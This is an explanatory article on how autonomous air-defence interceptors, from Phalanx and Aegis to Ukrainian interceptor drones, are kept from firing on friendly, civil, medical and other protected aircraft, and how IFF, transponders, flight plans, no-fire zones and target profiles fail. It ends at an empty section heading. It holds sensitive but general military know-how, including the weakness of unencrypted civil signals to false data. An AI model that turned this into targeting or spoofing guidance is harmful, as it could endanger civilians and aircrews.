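# How autonomous interceptors are constrained to spare some parties and not others

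## What an interceptor does between detection and firing

An interceptor is a weapon that destroys or disables an object in flight, such as a drone, a missile or an aircraft. Some interceptors are missiles, others are guns or lasers, and many of those now used over Ukraine are small drones that ram their target or explode beside it. Engineers automated air defence earlier than most other kinds of combat because a fast missile can leave a crew only seconds to respond. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that warships carry as a last defence against missiles, entered service with the US Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) lists the steps the Phalanx performs without operator input during an engagement: search, detection, threat evaluation, tracking, firing and a check on whether the shot worked.

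A weapon of this kind is an autonomous weapon system, which selects and engages targets without further human action once activated (following the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09). So far such weapons have mostly been used against enemy missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. Sari expects machine learning to widen the range of both targets and places. An interceptor over a city shares the sky with airliners, ambulance helicopters and its own side's drones, so it has to be constrained not to fire on them.

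### One engagement, step by step

Russia launches large numbers of Shaheds, Iranian-designed attack drones, at Ukrainian cities. For example, one might fly at night toward a power station guarded by an interceptor battery.

Detection begins when radar, cameras or microphones pick up something that stands out from the background. At this stage, the signal could still come from a bird or a patch of rain. Engineers set how strong a signal must be to count as a detection. Raising this threshold reduces false detections from birds but makes the system more likely to miss a small plastic drone.

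Software then links successive detections into a track, a running record of one object's position, speed, course and presumed identity. Every later step relies on the track, so an error in it carries into those steps. If two aircraft cross and the software swaps their tracks, a correct judgement that one is hostile is applied to the other.

Classifying a track means working out what kind of object it represents. Older systems do this with fixed rules about speed, height and radar signature. Newer ones often use a learned classifier, which is software trained on examples that usually gives a confidence score with its answer. The Ukrainian Zerov-8 interceptor drone has a learned classifier. According to its developer, quoted in Philip Butterworth-Hayes's 2026 catalogue of interceptor drones, the module analyses an object's movement and heat signature, highlights the object on the pilot's screen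 and keeps following it, while the pilot chooses the direction of approach.

Identifying the object means establishing whose it is, and a classifier can label the type correctly without establishing this. Both armies in Ukraine fly the same commercial quadcopters, so the crew cannot tell who is flying one from the label "quadcopter", even when the classifier is nearly certain. That evidence has to come from a filed flight plan, a call from the neighbouring unit, or a coded reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query.

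Next, either an officer looking at the individual track or a standing order must authorise the shot. The standing order sets in advance how certain the identification must be. This is the natural place for a hard constraint, a fixed rule that forbids an engagement regardless of the rest of the system's confidence. The battery may fire only if the classifier's score clears its threshold *and* no such rule applies. If the rule were only an input to a weighted score, a high enough classifier score could override it. Designers can also apply such rules at other stages, for instance by excluding a sector of sky from detection or by calling off a missile already in flight.

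A gun's role in the engagement ends when it fires, but a missile or drone has to find its target again at close range, and may use a second learned classifier to do so. Octopus, a British-Ukrainian interceptor drone, steers itself by image recognition in the final phase, while some of its competitors depend on guidance from the ground throughout, according to *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine's Air Defences*, published by RUSI, a London defence think tank. A rule that applies only at the moment of authorisation therefore covers the track that the operator approved, but not a different aircraft that the seeker might lock on to thirty seconds later.

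The last step is to assess whether the Shahed came down. If the system wrongly concludes that the drone is still flying, it wastes a second interceptor. If it mistakes a miss for a hit, the drone gets through to the power station.

### Defended, spared, open to attack

A defended party is one the interceptor is assigned to protect. A spared party is one that some rule forbids the interceptor to engage. A party is open to attack if it fits the system's target profile, which is the general description of shape, heat, speed or radar signature that an object must match before the system may fire at it.

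A battery that defends a place may still fire on what belongs there, because being inside the defended area does not exempt an object from being targeted. Suppose the staff of a defended power station own a small inspection drone. While the drone is parked in its shed, the battery will fire to protect it. Once it takes off, its size, speed and heat resemble those of an enemy reconnaissance drone, so it fits the target profile. The battery may then shoot it down unless someone has entered the drone or its flight path as an exception.

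A foreign airliner ten kilometres above the same station is the reverse case. A rule spares it, but the battery is not assigned to defend it, so a threat to the airliner alone would not be a reason to fire. A stray glider may have none of the three roles, because the battery is not assigned to defend it, no rule protects it by name, and it does not resemble anything in the profile. A person therefore needs to decide each role separately.

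Fitting a target profile does not make something a lawful target either. That depends on international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict, and chiefly on three rules:

- Distinction: attackers may direct force only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: an attack is unlawful if the civilian harm to expect from it would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
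- Precautions: those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must take all feasible steps to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians.

An incoming missile raises little doubt under the rule of distinction, because it is a military objective by nature. But the missile has to come down somewhere, as does the interceptor if it misses, so an interception over a city also raises questions of proportionality and precaution.

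### Choosing a target and homing on one

Writers on autonomous weapons usually distinguish three degrees of human involvement. In the strictest, called "human in the loop", a person must approve each shot. With a human "on the loop", the system fires by itself unless a person watching it stops it. With a human "out of the loop", no person takes part after activation. The same weapon can often run in more than one of these modes, so the degree of involvement depends on settings and orders as much as on design.

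These labels don't specify what the person has decided, which matters a good deal for interceptors. Many guided weapons steer themselves to a target but don't select it. Sari's example is an anti-radiation missile, which homes on radar emissions. When a crew fires one at a particular radar, the crew has already chosen the target, and the missile only refines its point of impact. The Israeli Harpy also attacks radars, but its operators need not know where any radar is. They send it to an area, where it circles, compares the emissions it picks up with a stored library of hostile signatures, and dives on a match. Neither weapon is an interceptor, but the same distinction applies to interceptors. If an operator points a drone at a particular Shahed, the operator has chosen the target, whereas a drone launched to patrol a valley and hit any Shahed that turns up would select the target itself.

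Most definitions of autonomous weapons depend on the word "select", and Sari argues that no authoritative account exists of what selecting involves. In NATO doctrine, selection is a series of steps. Staff start with a broad pool of candidates and repeatedly narrow it by political, operational and legal criteria, until a final positive identification matches the approved target to the object in front of the weapon. For targets that appear without warning, crews apply the same filters in a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess. An air-defence engagement looks much like this shorter sequence.

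From this Sari draws three possibilities. A weapon might carry out the whole narrowing process by itself, which Sari considers unrealistic for any deployed weapon at present. The usual counter-example is the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya in 2020, which a United Nations panel credited with a "fire, forget and find" capability, but the panel's account does not establish that the drone carried out the whole process on board. At the other extreme, a weapon might select nothing and only strike a target that a person has already picked. In between, people fix a category in advance and the machine finds the members. Even then, people have built the target profile and set the level of certainty that a match requires. Selection is therefore never wholly automatic, and Sari thinks the useful question is which parts of it a weapon's operators have handed over.

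The maker of the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided munition with learned target recognition, says the pilot chooses the type of target and assigns each weapon a target before release. The maker also says the customer's policy and rules of engagement determine whether the munition may go after something else when it cannot find its assigned target, so this permission can change without anyone rebuilding the weapon.

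Governments have been arguing over the same boundary in a UN group of experts on lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva. Britain told the group in 2018 that Phalanx detects targets within limits its controller has set, but does not both detect and select them by its own reasoning. Sari prefers a broader reading, under which a weapon selects a target when it matches an object to a stored profile and commits to fire, as Phalanx does. The group's draft of June 2026 covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage" a target without intervention by a human operator. It excludes weapons for which the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets.

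Some delegations object to defining these weapons as ones that perform all three functions alone, because one person who rubber-stamps whatever the machine proposes would be enough to take a weapon outside the definition. Sari considers the objection valid, but the paper's remedy is to read "select" broadly and look at how the work is divided between human and machine. The issue matters for interceptors because several of the newest leave the human only one or two clicks.

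### What is in service in 2026

Close-in guns such as Phalanx and the Dutch Goalkeeper are the oldest and most automated interceptors. Their crews make their main decision early, when they switch the gun to automatic mode. Missile batteries such as the American Patriot also use radar and computers to detect, track and classify targets automatically. Their crews can decide when to fire or, against fast missiles, let the battery fire automatically.

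Interceptor drones are a recent addition, and Ukraine uses them on an unprecedented scale. In February 2026 the commander of its unmanned air defences, Colonel Yurii Cherevashenko, said they accounted for 30% of the Russian drones Ukraine had destroyed, as Romanenko (2026) reported in *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*. The headline slightly overstates the figure, which excludes drones that got through. By May the share of Shaheds destroyed by interceptor drones had doubled in four months, according to the then defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, in Ukrinform's *Shahed drone interception rate doubled over past four months*.

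People still do most of the work of interception. *Interceptor Training and Employment* (Bower and Martire, 2026), an account by two American soldiers of a training course in Ukraine for the P1-SUN interceptor, describes a crew of two. The pilot flies by video link, works the cameras and arms the charge. The navigator, ideally the more experienced of the two, manages the route and the antenna and guides the pilot to the target by voice, using its position from a wider detection network. Nearly half the class failed the flying test that opened the course. Bower and Martire also say that identifying friendly forces is difficult, especially where the areas that different crews defend overlap, and they list flying over friendly personnel among the risks.

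In April 2026 they judged push-button interception "economically and operationally divorced from reality". It needs first-rate radars, expensive cameras and computing, and what they call temperamental AI models, which defeat the purpose of a cheap, expendable drone. In June, Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* reported, Fedorov announced that an interceptor had downed a Shahed in a combat trial in the Kharkiv region with 95% of the process automated, from launch to destruction. According to the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал's *Українські дрони-перехоплювачі вже автономно збивають "Шахеди"* (2026), the operator watches the targets move in real time, picks one and orders the strike, and the system then flies the interceptor there, recognises the Shahed and homes in on it.

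It is not clear what the 95% is a percentage of, and the remainder includes the two decisions that matter most for sparing anyone, which are what object to target and whether to fire. Under the Geneva wording, this would probably not be an autonomous weapon, because a person chose the specific target. That holds only as long as the recognition software finds the same Shahed the operator picked, and it might pick another if several aircraft are close together. If operators began to release the interceptor against any Shahed in an area, it would be closer to counting as an autonomous weapon, like the Harpy.

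A month later the Ukrainian company F-Drones showed LITAVR, which РБК-Україна's *В Україні показали роботу першого повністю автономного перехоплювача дронів* (2026) presented as the world's first fully autonomous interceptor of its type. The company says a person must still press "Start" and later "Intercept". Between the two commands, the drone takes off, flies towards the target using coordinates from a radar, locks on, slows down a few hundred metres short and follows the target until the second command. This account comes from the company's report on field tests, and combat trials are still to come.

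| | Phalanx | P1-SUN | Kharkiv trial system | LITAVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of evidence | Decades of service | Trainees' account | Minister's report of one combat trial | Maker's claim, field tests |
| Finding the target | Software | Outside sensors, relayed by the navigator | Live picture on the operator's screen | Coordinates from an outside radar |
| Picking this target | Software | Crew | Operator | Operator, with "Start" and "Intercept" |
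| Permission to fire | Crew, in advance | Crew | Operator | Operator, with "Intercept" |
| Final approach | None after the shell leaves the gun | Pilot | Software | Software |
| Source | Sari | Bower and Martire | 24 Канал | РБК-Україна |

The makers' descriptions that Butterworth-Hayes collected cover the same range. Pilots fly the Ukrainian TAF I-10 by hand. The Latvian BLAZE detects and locks on by itself but waits for an operator's confirmation, and the French GOBI recognises and tracks targets without outside input, with a human in the loop. The catalogue entry for the Ukrainian Bagnet describes automatic launch, machine vision and a direct hit without GPS or radio, and mentions no human step. These sales descriptions are weak evidence of what a crew does at night in bad weather.

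Independent observers are more cautious. In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande write that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a machine that does everything on board, from navigation to choosing the target. They are writing about drones in general and are not entirely consistent, since they later say that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Yuriy Kasianov, a former leader of a Ukrainian drone team, told the Kyiv Independent in late 2025 that every interceptor drone needs an experienced operator, a team and a radar station. The Kharkiv trial weakens his claim about the operator's experience, because the software did the flying, but it did not remove the need for radar or reduce the cost.

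Faster targets, however, leave less time for a human check. Russia now also sends jet-powered Shaheds, and faster drones can cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile gun crews from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*. An operator with a minute can look at a track, ask the neighbouring unit about it and refuse to approve the attack. An operator with six seconds can hardly do more than approve the machine's choice, and LITAVR risks losing a target that is pulling away if it slows down to wait for a click. A third of the jet Shaheds evaded interception in October, according to Katola's *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds* (2026). That same month Fedorov, by then out of office, presented a new interceptor that had brought down two jet drones heading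 for Kyiv. The Ukrainian site Texty, in *Новий український перехоплювач уже збиває реактивні дрони* (2026), listed automatic interception among the developers' plans.

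## How friends and protected parties are encoded

An operator with six seconds to approve a shot depends on what other people entered into the system beforehand. No sensor measures whether someone must not be harmed, so engineers and staff officers enter substitutes that a sensor or a database can check, such as a coded reply, a position, a line on a map or a shape. Each substitute works only while it matches the party it stands for. If an air ambulance's transponder fails in flight, the law still protects the aircraft, but the air-defence battery below no longer receives the signal that identified it as protected.

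### Signals the object sends

Military identification friend or foe (IFF) is the oldest of these methods. A ship or ground station sends a query at 1030 MHz, and a transponder on the aircraft answers at 1090 MHz. In the early military modes, the answer was a plain number, which an enemy could copy. Mode 5, the current NATO standard, encrypts the exchange. The ship or station sends a challenge based on a secret key that changes on a schedule, and only a transponder loaded with the same key can produce the right answer.

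A valid answer shows that the aircraft carries a working transponder with the current key, and it is usually safe to infer that the aircraft is friendly. It is not similarly safe to infer from a missing answer that the aircraft is hostile. A friendly aircraft may fail to answer because the transponder has broken, because the ground crew loaded the previous day's key, because a hill or the aircraft's own wing blocks the signal, or because the pilot switched the transponder off to stay hidden. During the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft although the batteries and the aircraft had IFF equipment.

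IFF also protects only those who hold keys issued by an armed force. Airlines and relief agencies don't get them, so civil aircraft need another signal. Their transponders use the same two frequencies as IFF and reply to air traffic control with a four-digit code, the altitude and, in newer sets, a permanent address for the aircraft. Most airliners also transmit ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast), which sends out the aircraft's identity, altitude, speed and satellite-derived position about twice a second without waiting for a query. Anyone with a cheap receiver can pick this up, and flight-tracking websites depend on it.

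Neither civil signal is encrypted or contains proof of who sent it. An air-defence crew can compare the broadcast position with its own radar. A match confirms that something is flying there, but not that it is an airliner. Jamming of satellite navigation, which is common near war zones, can also cause a genuine broadcast to give the wrong position.

The counterpart for small drones is Remote ID, which American and European rules now require on many civil drones. The drone broadcasts a serial or session number, its own position and the position of its pilot or take-off point, usually over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. These signals are short-range, so a battery needs receivers near the drone to use them. Kaspersky, which sells anti-drone equipment, warns that drone beacons and transponders are both vulnerable to false data because their channels are unencrypted. The company also says an up-to-date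 database is crucial to any friend-or-foe system. A serial number gives the crew a reason to hold fire only once someone has listed it as a friend's, and a drone bought last week may not be listed yet.

Annex I of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, provides three signals for identifying medical aircraft: a flashing blue light, a radio message and a transponder code reserved for such aircraft. The radio message opens with the international urgency call and the word "medical", then gives the aircraft's call sign, position, route and timing. The parties to a conflict choose the transponder code, jointly or alone, following procedures recommended by the International Civil Aviation Organization. An interceptor's software therefore cannot recognize the code until someone has chosen it, told the other side and entered it.

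The treaty was written with human observers in mind. A gunner can see a blue light and a radio operator can hear the word "medical", but a radar-guided gun normally has no input for either. The transponder code is the only one of the three signals that can reach the software unless a person passes on the other two.

Under the annex, the signals only help others recognise an aircraft that the law already protects. Even so, the Protocol relies heavily on arrangements made in advance. Where opposing ground forces are in contact, a medical aircraft without a prior agreement flies at its own risk, although anyone who recognises it must still respect it. In practice, a battery crew would want the flight details before take-off as well as the signal during the flight.

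### Known positions and filed routes

A force can also spare its own aircraft by tracking their positions. Aircraft, ships and batteries on Link 16, NATO's main tactical data link, regularly report their position and identity to the rest of the network. The battery's software compares these reports with its radar tracks and labels a track as friendly if the position, height and course match. The training course that Bower and Martire attended in Ukraine used a simpler version, in which the navigator followed the mission on a tablet with an app similar to ATAK, which shows soldiers their own side's positions on a map.

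The comparison goes wrong more easily than one might expect, for reasons given in *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems* (Bath, 2020), an introduction to US Navy air defence from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. Networks deliver data with different delays, biases and gaps. Units built in different decades for different missions follow different rules for numbering and identifying tracks, and each source expresses the accuracy of a position differently. The software has to reconcile these differences to produce a single picture.

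If a position report from a friendly jet flying at 250 metres per second arrives ten seconds late, the jet is already two and a half kilometres from the reported position. The software may fail to match the report to the jet's radar track, which leaves a "friend" label in empty sky and the jet's track unlabelled. If another aircraft is near the old position, it may get the label instead.

The American armed services have tried to measure how well such a picture holds together. Among the measures Bath lists are four that bear on sparing anyone:

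- completeness of identification, meaning that every tracked object has some label other than "unknown"
- accuracy, meaning that the labels are right
- clarity, meaning that no object has conflicting labels
- commonality, meaning that all units hold the same number, position and identity for the same track

Completeness and accuracy can conflict. A crew under pressure to clear the unknowns from its screen can reach full completeness by guessing, which makes its labels less accurate. Commonality has a similar weakness, because a network that shares labels efficiently will also share wrong ones.

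Flight plans help identify civil traffic in roughly the way position reports help identify military traffic. The software, or an officer with a list, checks whether a track is on a filed route at about the right height and time. A match shows that someone expected an aircraft there. The check relies on the pilot flying as filed and air traffic controllers passing on any change, so a two-hour delay or a detour around a thunderstorm can cause a mismatch. Many harmless aircraft fly without a filed plan, including many gliders, private drones and helicopters on emergency calls.

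### Places and times

Commanders can use location instead of identity to decide what to spare. Staff publish corridors through which their own aircraft may fly home at a set height and during set hours, and they order batteries not to fire into those corridors. They can close a zone to all but approved flights, so that anything else inside it warrants a closer look. They can also block a weapon from firing in part of its arc, such as toward an airport. Warship guns have long had similar cut-outs that stop them from firing while pointed at the ship's own mast.

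Geographic limits are some of the easiest to build as hard constraints. The software only has to check whether a position is inside a boundary, whether the height is between two values and whether the time is within a set period. The object does not have to cooperate at the moment of engagement, and no classifier has to recognise anything.

Corridors and forbidden zones depend on everyone working from the same map and schedule. An aircraft with battle damage may return an hour late by the shortest route, outside the corridor. A battery that missed the latest order still enforces the previous day's boundaries. An interceptor drone whose satellite navigation is jammed may compute that it is outside a forbidden zone when it is inside. A corridor also protects any hostile aircraft flying in it, so crews usually want some further sign that an aircraft belongs there.

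A rule based only on the target's position at launch may still allow a collision inside the zone it was meant to keep clear, because the target keeps moving while the missile flies. A target moving at 250 metres per second covers five kilometres during a twenty-second flight. A better rule would also test the predicted intercept point and repeat the test during the flight.

The US Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* calls for similar limits. Testing must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will "complete engagements within a timeframe and geographic area" consistent with what its commander and operator intend. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get more input from the operator. An interceptor drone that has lost its radio link cannot get that input, so it must be able to end the engagement on its own.

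Limits on where an interceptor flies also protect people from the interceptor itself. On the P1-SUN course, trainees had to bring the drone back on a path parallel to the take-off direction and keep it away from friendly personnel, because it could fall on them if it lost its link or a motor failed. Bower and Martire want American crews to confirm the return corridor as part of a standard checklist before every mission.

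Weapons that choose their own targets can still depend on boundaries drawn by people. Amir (2026) reports in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that in September 2026 a Swedish drone picked a target and bombed it, but relied on a map that a human had drawn. That drone attacks targets on the ground, but the same division of labour would suit an interceptor equally well, with people choosing the area and software choosing targets within it.

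### Target profiles

The mechanisms described so far mostly list exceptions. A target profile instead defines what the weapon may engage, and the weapon leaves everything else alone. This means no one has to list gliders or weather balloons in advance, provided that they don't resemble the profile.

A narrower target profile spares more parties. According to Butterworth-Hayes, the makers of the Zerov-8's detection module, TFL Anti-Shahed, intend it for Shahed-type targets. A Shahed is a triangular wing a few metres long with a propeller at the back, and very few civil aircraft look like that. A module that accepts only this shape as a target spares airliners, helicopters and ordinary quadcopters without needing a signal from them.

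Other developers want much wider coverage. The same catalogue describes a plan by the Danish firm Terma and the Ukrainian firm Odd Systems for an interceptor that can deal with anything from small copters such as the Mavic to long-range attack drones like the Shahed. The Mavic is a camera drone sold in shops and flown by wedding photographers and rescue teams as well as soldiers. A target profile that includes it can't protect any of these users, so some other mechanism has to.

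Even a narrow profile cannot show who operates a drone. The United States now fields LUCAS, an attack drone modelled on the Shahed, so a profile based on shape would probably match both. The same problem arises when cameras are used to identify people on the ground. DroneXL (2026) reported in June that SkyFall, which makes the P1-SUN, was among the companies quietly testing software that can pick out people, and that telling friendly forces from enemy combatants by camera remained an unsolved problem.

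The software also has little time to decide. The Bullet, a Ukrainian interceptor in the catalogue, flies at up to 309 kilometres an hour and recognises targets at up to 600 metres. At top speed, it would close that distance in about four seconds if it met a Shahed flying at 200 kilometres an hour head-on, or in about twenty if it approached from behind. In that time, the software has to judge from a small, shaking and often thermal image whether the object matches a target. Much less of a Shahed's distinctive outline is also visible head-on than from above or below.

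A profile can also fail without hurting anyone, by matching a decoy and wasting an interceptor. Russia sends large numbers of cheap decoys, such as the Gerbera, along with its Shaheds to use up interceptors this way. Tightening the profile to exclude decoys saves interceptors but raises the chance that a real Shahed gets through.

### Third parties beyond the target

A laser can also harm something far behind its target. If the beam misses, or stays on after the target has broken up, it continues in a straight line. When the target is above the horizon, that line leads into space, where the beam could dazzle or damage a satellite's sensors. The satellite doesn't respond to identification queries or match a profile, so US forces protect it by calculation.

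Specialists call the process laser deconfliction. DEPS's *Laser Deconfliction* (2025), a course description from a professional society for directed-energy weapons, describes it as using "predictive avoidance" to protect space assets from accidental illumination. The laser's operators supply its location, its characteristics and where it will point. Analysts then use known orbits to work out when a satellite will cross the beam's path, and the operators keep the laser off at those times.

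The Laser Clearinghouse, a small military office, runs this for the Department of Defense. Vandenberg Space Force Base's *Laser tagged* described a three-person team that registers new lasers, schedules their use and checks them for conflicts. The office's remit covers people in space as well as satellites. The department's *Management of Laser Illumination of Objects in Space* (2016) governs this work and replaced an instruction from 2000.

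A Laser Clearinghouse registration form (2025) describes two ways US Space Command can clear a laser under that rule. It can check the proposed laser use against "key objects in space" itself, or it can certify the laser system's own process for avoiding satellites. Certification is much more useful for a laser interceptor, because an air-defence crew cannot choose when or from what angle a drone will arrive, whereas an observatory that uses a laser to sharpen its images can plan a night ahead and wait for a schedule. The avoidance calculation is then built into the weapon as a check that keeps the beam off whenever its path would cross a listed satellite.

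The calculation can be very precise because satellites follow predictable orbits. It goes wrong when a satellite has manoeuvred since the last update or is missing from the catalogue. Someone also has to decide which objects count as key. There is no similar calculation for a paraglider behind the drone, because paragliders are not catalogued.

### Aegis doctrine statements

A combat system has to combine all this evidence into a decision. Aegis, which links the radars, computers and weapons of US Navy cruisers and destroyers, does this with explicit rules. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper on military AI from Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists Aegis with Phalanx and Patriot among the systems that can select and engage targets without a human under defined conditions. On Aegis, the crew defines those conditions in "doctrine".

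Doctrine here means settings in a computer, rather than the published guidance on how to fight that the word denotes in ordinary military language. Bath describes it as a set of rules for how the ship's system reacts to what its sensors report. Identification doctrine specifies what further evidence is needed, in the circumstances of the day, to identify an object conclusively. The software then compares the track's identity, type and movement with operational doctrine to decide whether to engage. Sailors enter some of these rules by hand. The Department of Defense's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for technical manuals, refers to the "manual insertion" of doctrine to adjust and select the system's automated reactions.

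The Navy does not publish the statements its ships use. The following set is an invented illustration of the form such rules can take, with the numbers left out:

1. If a track gives a valid encrypted IFF reply, then label it "friend".
2. If a track follows a published air route at an airliner's height and speed and returns a civil transponder code, then label it "neutral".
3. If a track comes from the threat direction, flies faster and lower than the set limits, and has no label yet, then label it "hostile".
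4. If a hostile track is heading for the ship and has come within the set range, then engage it.
5. If a track is a friend or a neutral, or the shot would pass through a blocked sector, then do not engage it, whatever the other rules say.

An airliner on its usual route gets the label "neutral", and the last rule protects it. A missile skimming the waves from the threat direction gets the label "hostile", and the ship fires once the missile is close enough. A friendly helicopter with a dead transponder flies too slowly to count as hostile, so it gets no label. These rules don't determine what happens to it, so the outcome depends on the crew's default for unidentified objects.

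A friendly jet with a dead transponder is in more danger than one that can identify itself. If it returns low and fast from the enemy's direction, it meets every condition for the label "hostile". The last rule, which protects friends, does not apply because the jet has not been identified as one, so the ship fires on it. The software applies the rules correctly, but whoever wrote them assumed that a friendly aircraft would answer an identification signal.

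Rules in this form are considerably easier to check and change than a learned classifier. An officer can read them before a patrol and see that the jet has a problem. A test team can run thousands of recorded tracks through them and see which rule caused each result. The crew can also change a single limit when the ship moves from the open ocean to a strait full of airliners. But someone has to foresee each situation and write a rule for it. Bath noted in 2020 that combat systems did little to combine background knowledge and intelligence numerically with the ship's own sensor data. If intelligence officers learn that an evacuation flight will leave a nearby airport at noon, a person probably has to turn that into a rule or pass it on by voice.

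When the rule to engage is met, the system may fire or only recommend the shot, depending on the mode the crew has set. The related system on US aircraft carriers and amphibious ships has the same range of modes, according to the Navy training text *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*. It merges detections from radar, IFF and receivers that pick up an object's own radio and radar emissions, then either shows the operator a recommendation or, in automatic mode, fires the weapons itself.

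In The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy's Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat System*, Rich Calabrese, a director at Lockheed Martin, which develops Aegis, said that the system could in theory have run fully autonomously from the start, and that crews choose how far to trust it. The newer software shows operators probabilities or reasons for its choices, but Calabrese said events move so fast that "there's really no time for the operator to be in the loop". The human is instead "on the loop" through command by negation, in which the system acts unless an operator vetoes it. A sailor can use that veto to spare a party that no rule mentions, but only if something on the screen gives a reason for doubt before the missile launches.

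### A friend signal for small drones

Military IFF is poorly suited to small drones. A transponder and its encryption add weight and cost to a machine that crews expect to lose, and the enemy could capture a device with valid keys each time one is lost. Small drones still need some way to identify themselves, because Ukrainian crews lose them to their own side's jammers and air defence as well as to Russia's, and thousands of interceptors add to the risk.

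UA DroneID is a Ukrainian system for identifying drones as friend or foe. Its developers are Aerorozvidka, a Ukrainian non-governmental organisation that works on military drones, and Cossack Labs, a security engineering company. They started the project in 2023 as drone use rose sharply and showed the system at the Defense Tech Valley exhibition in 2025, according to Odessa Journal's *'Aerorozvidka' and Cossack Labs unveil UA droneID to identify friend-or-foe*. Ukraine's defence and digital ministries signed a memorandum with both organisations. Cossack Labs says the main goal is to reduce losses to "friendly fire" from electronic warfare and air defence.

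A drone's identification can reach a defender by two routes. In the direct route, shown in a diagram from Cossack Labs, an interrogator queries the drone and a module on board replies with its tag. In the other, the drone's ground station forwards its identity and position to a network, and command systems keep a local copy. A drone out of the interrogator's range may still appear on the command system's map, and a drone whose ground station has lost its connection may still answer a query. Heavy jamming could cut both routes, and a flying drone's stored position goes out of date within seconds.

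Cossack Labs expects to help duty officers in coordination centres, drone crews and the services that run unmanned systems. The tag's information therefore goes to a person, who can tell a battery or a jammer crew to hold off. An interceptor could spare the drone in its own last seconds of flight only if its software also queried the tag or received the map, which would require more equipment on a cheap machine.

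Ukraine's defence ministry has linked the project to DELTA, the military's shared digital picture of the battlefield. In a report carried by Nordot, an official expected the link to reduce friendly fire, preserve more Ukrainian drones and help analyse how units use them. The ministry's innovation centre had also shown the technology to NATO countries through DELTA.

It is harder to establish how many drones carry the tag. Cossack Labs' *Cybersecurity for autonomous systems in contested environments* presents UA DroneID as part of a country-scale standard and says that the company supports more than twenty drone makers, but that figure covers all its security work, not just the tag. A friend signal also has to get through crowded radio bands, whichever band it uses. Bower and Martire found that only about six to eight drones could share an area on the band around 5.8 GHz before congestion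 became a serious problem.

Russia is working on the same problem by extending its existing IFF system to drones. Defense Mirror's *Rostec Begins Testing 'Friend or Foe' System for Drones* (2025) reports that Rostec, the state arms group, began testing a 90-gram drone transponder in spring 2025, with a stated range of up to 100 kilometres and a ceiling of 5 kilometres. United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, says the transponder communicates with ground stations through Russia's national IFF protocol, much as tactical aircraft do. That would let air-defence crews identify drones and crewed aircraft with the same system. The range is the developer's figure, and a drone flying just above the trees is very unlikely to achieve it.

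Any device that answers queries also emits a signal that an enemy might notice. Yaroslav Honchar, who heads Aerorozvidka, said in Militarnyi's *Russia begins testing IFF system for drones* that it is "a fact" that an IFF system can affect a drone's visibility. He nevertheless saw its main purpose as coordinating aircraft and drones in shared airspace. A reconnaissance crew near the front may prefer the risk of being shot at by its own side's gunners to the risk of being detected by the enemy.

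Public evidence suggests that NATO forces have only partly solved the problem of identifying friendly drones. Manufacturers sell Mode 5 transponders small enough for medium-sized drones, but they remain too costly for the cheap quadcopters that armies now buy in bulk. Joint operations make the problem harder. *Instant Friend-or-Foe Identification for Stealth Devices in Coalition-Drone Swarms* (Lassfolk and Kari, 2025) considers swarms of drones from different countries, with different capabilities and levels of trust. If all allies share one key, the capture of a single drone may compromise it for everyone, but with separate national keys a Finnish interceptor cannot tell at once whether a Polish drone is a friend.

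Two other research projects address the silent drone. *Development of the "friend-or-foe" identification system on the basis of programmable radiomodems* (Hulianytskyi, Ogurtsov and Korolyov) proposes backup identification channels that use modern encryption on reprogrammable radios, so that a friendly drone can still be identified if it loses one channel. *Micro-Doppler-Coded Drone Identification via Resonant Tagging* (Vovchuk, Khobzei and colleagues) studies tags that put a recognisable pattern into a drone's radar echo. The tags are intended for city delivery drones, as a supplement to active broadcasts. They are much less suitable for military drones, because being easier for radar to recognise could endanger them over enemy lines.

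The effect of missing data depends on the mechanism. If an IFF reply is missing, the system has one less reason to hold fire, whereas a weapon that needs a profile match cannot fire without a usable camera image. Much of an interceptor's safety depends on which of these two approaches its designers chose.

| Mechanism | What it checks | Whom it can spare | If the signal or data is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
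| Military IFF | Correct coded reply to a query | Aircraft with current keys | A friend looks like any other unidentified object |
| Civil transponder and ADS-B | Code, identity and broadcast position | Airliners and other equipped aircraft | The crew falls back on route, height and speed |
| Remote ID | Broadcast serial or session number and position | Listed civil drones within receiver range | The drone looks like any other small drone |
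| Medical signals (Annex I) | Blue light, radio message, agreed transponder code | Medical aircraft | Legal protection continues, but the crew may not recognise the aircraft |
| Shared friendly tracks | Match between a reported position and a radar track | Units on the same network | The track has no friend label, or the label sits on the wrong object |
| Flight plans | Match with a filed route, height and time | Flights that filed and kept to the plan | The flight appears unexpected |
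| Corridors and blocked sectors | Position, height and time | Anyone inside the boundary | An old map leaves new corridors open to fire; a wrong position can defeat the check |
| Target profile | Shape, heat, speed or radar signature | Anything that does not resemble the target | No match, so no permission to fire, if the designers require one |
| Laser clearance | Beam path against known orbits | Listed satellites and crewed spacecraft | An unlisted satellite has no protection; without clearance the laser should stay off |
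| UA DroneID | Tag in a reply, or position on the network | Ukrainian drones fitted with the system | The crew must rely on the other route or on a call to the neighbouring unit |

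## Who falls outside the protection

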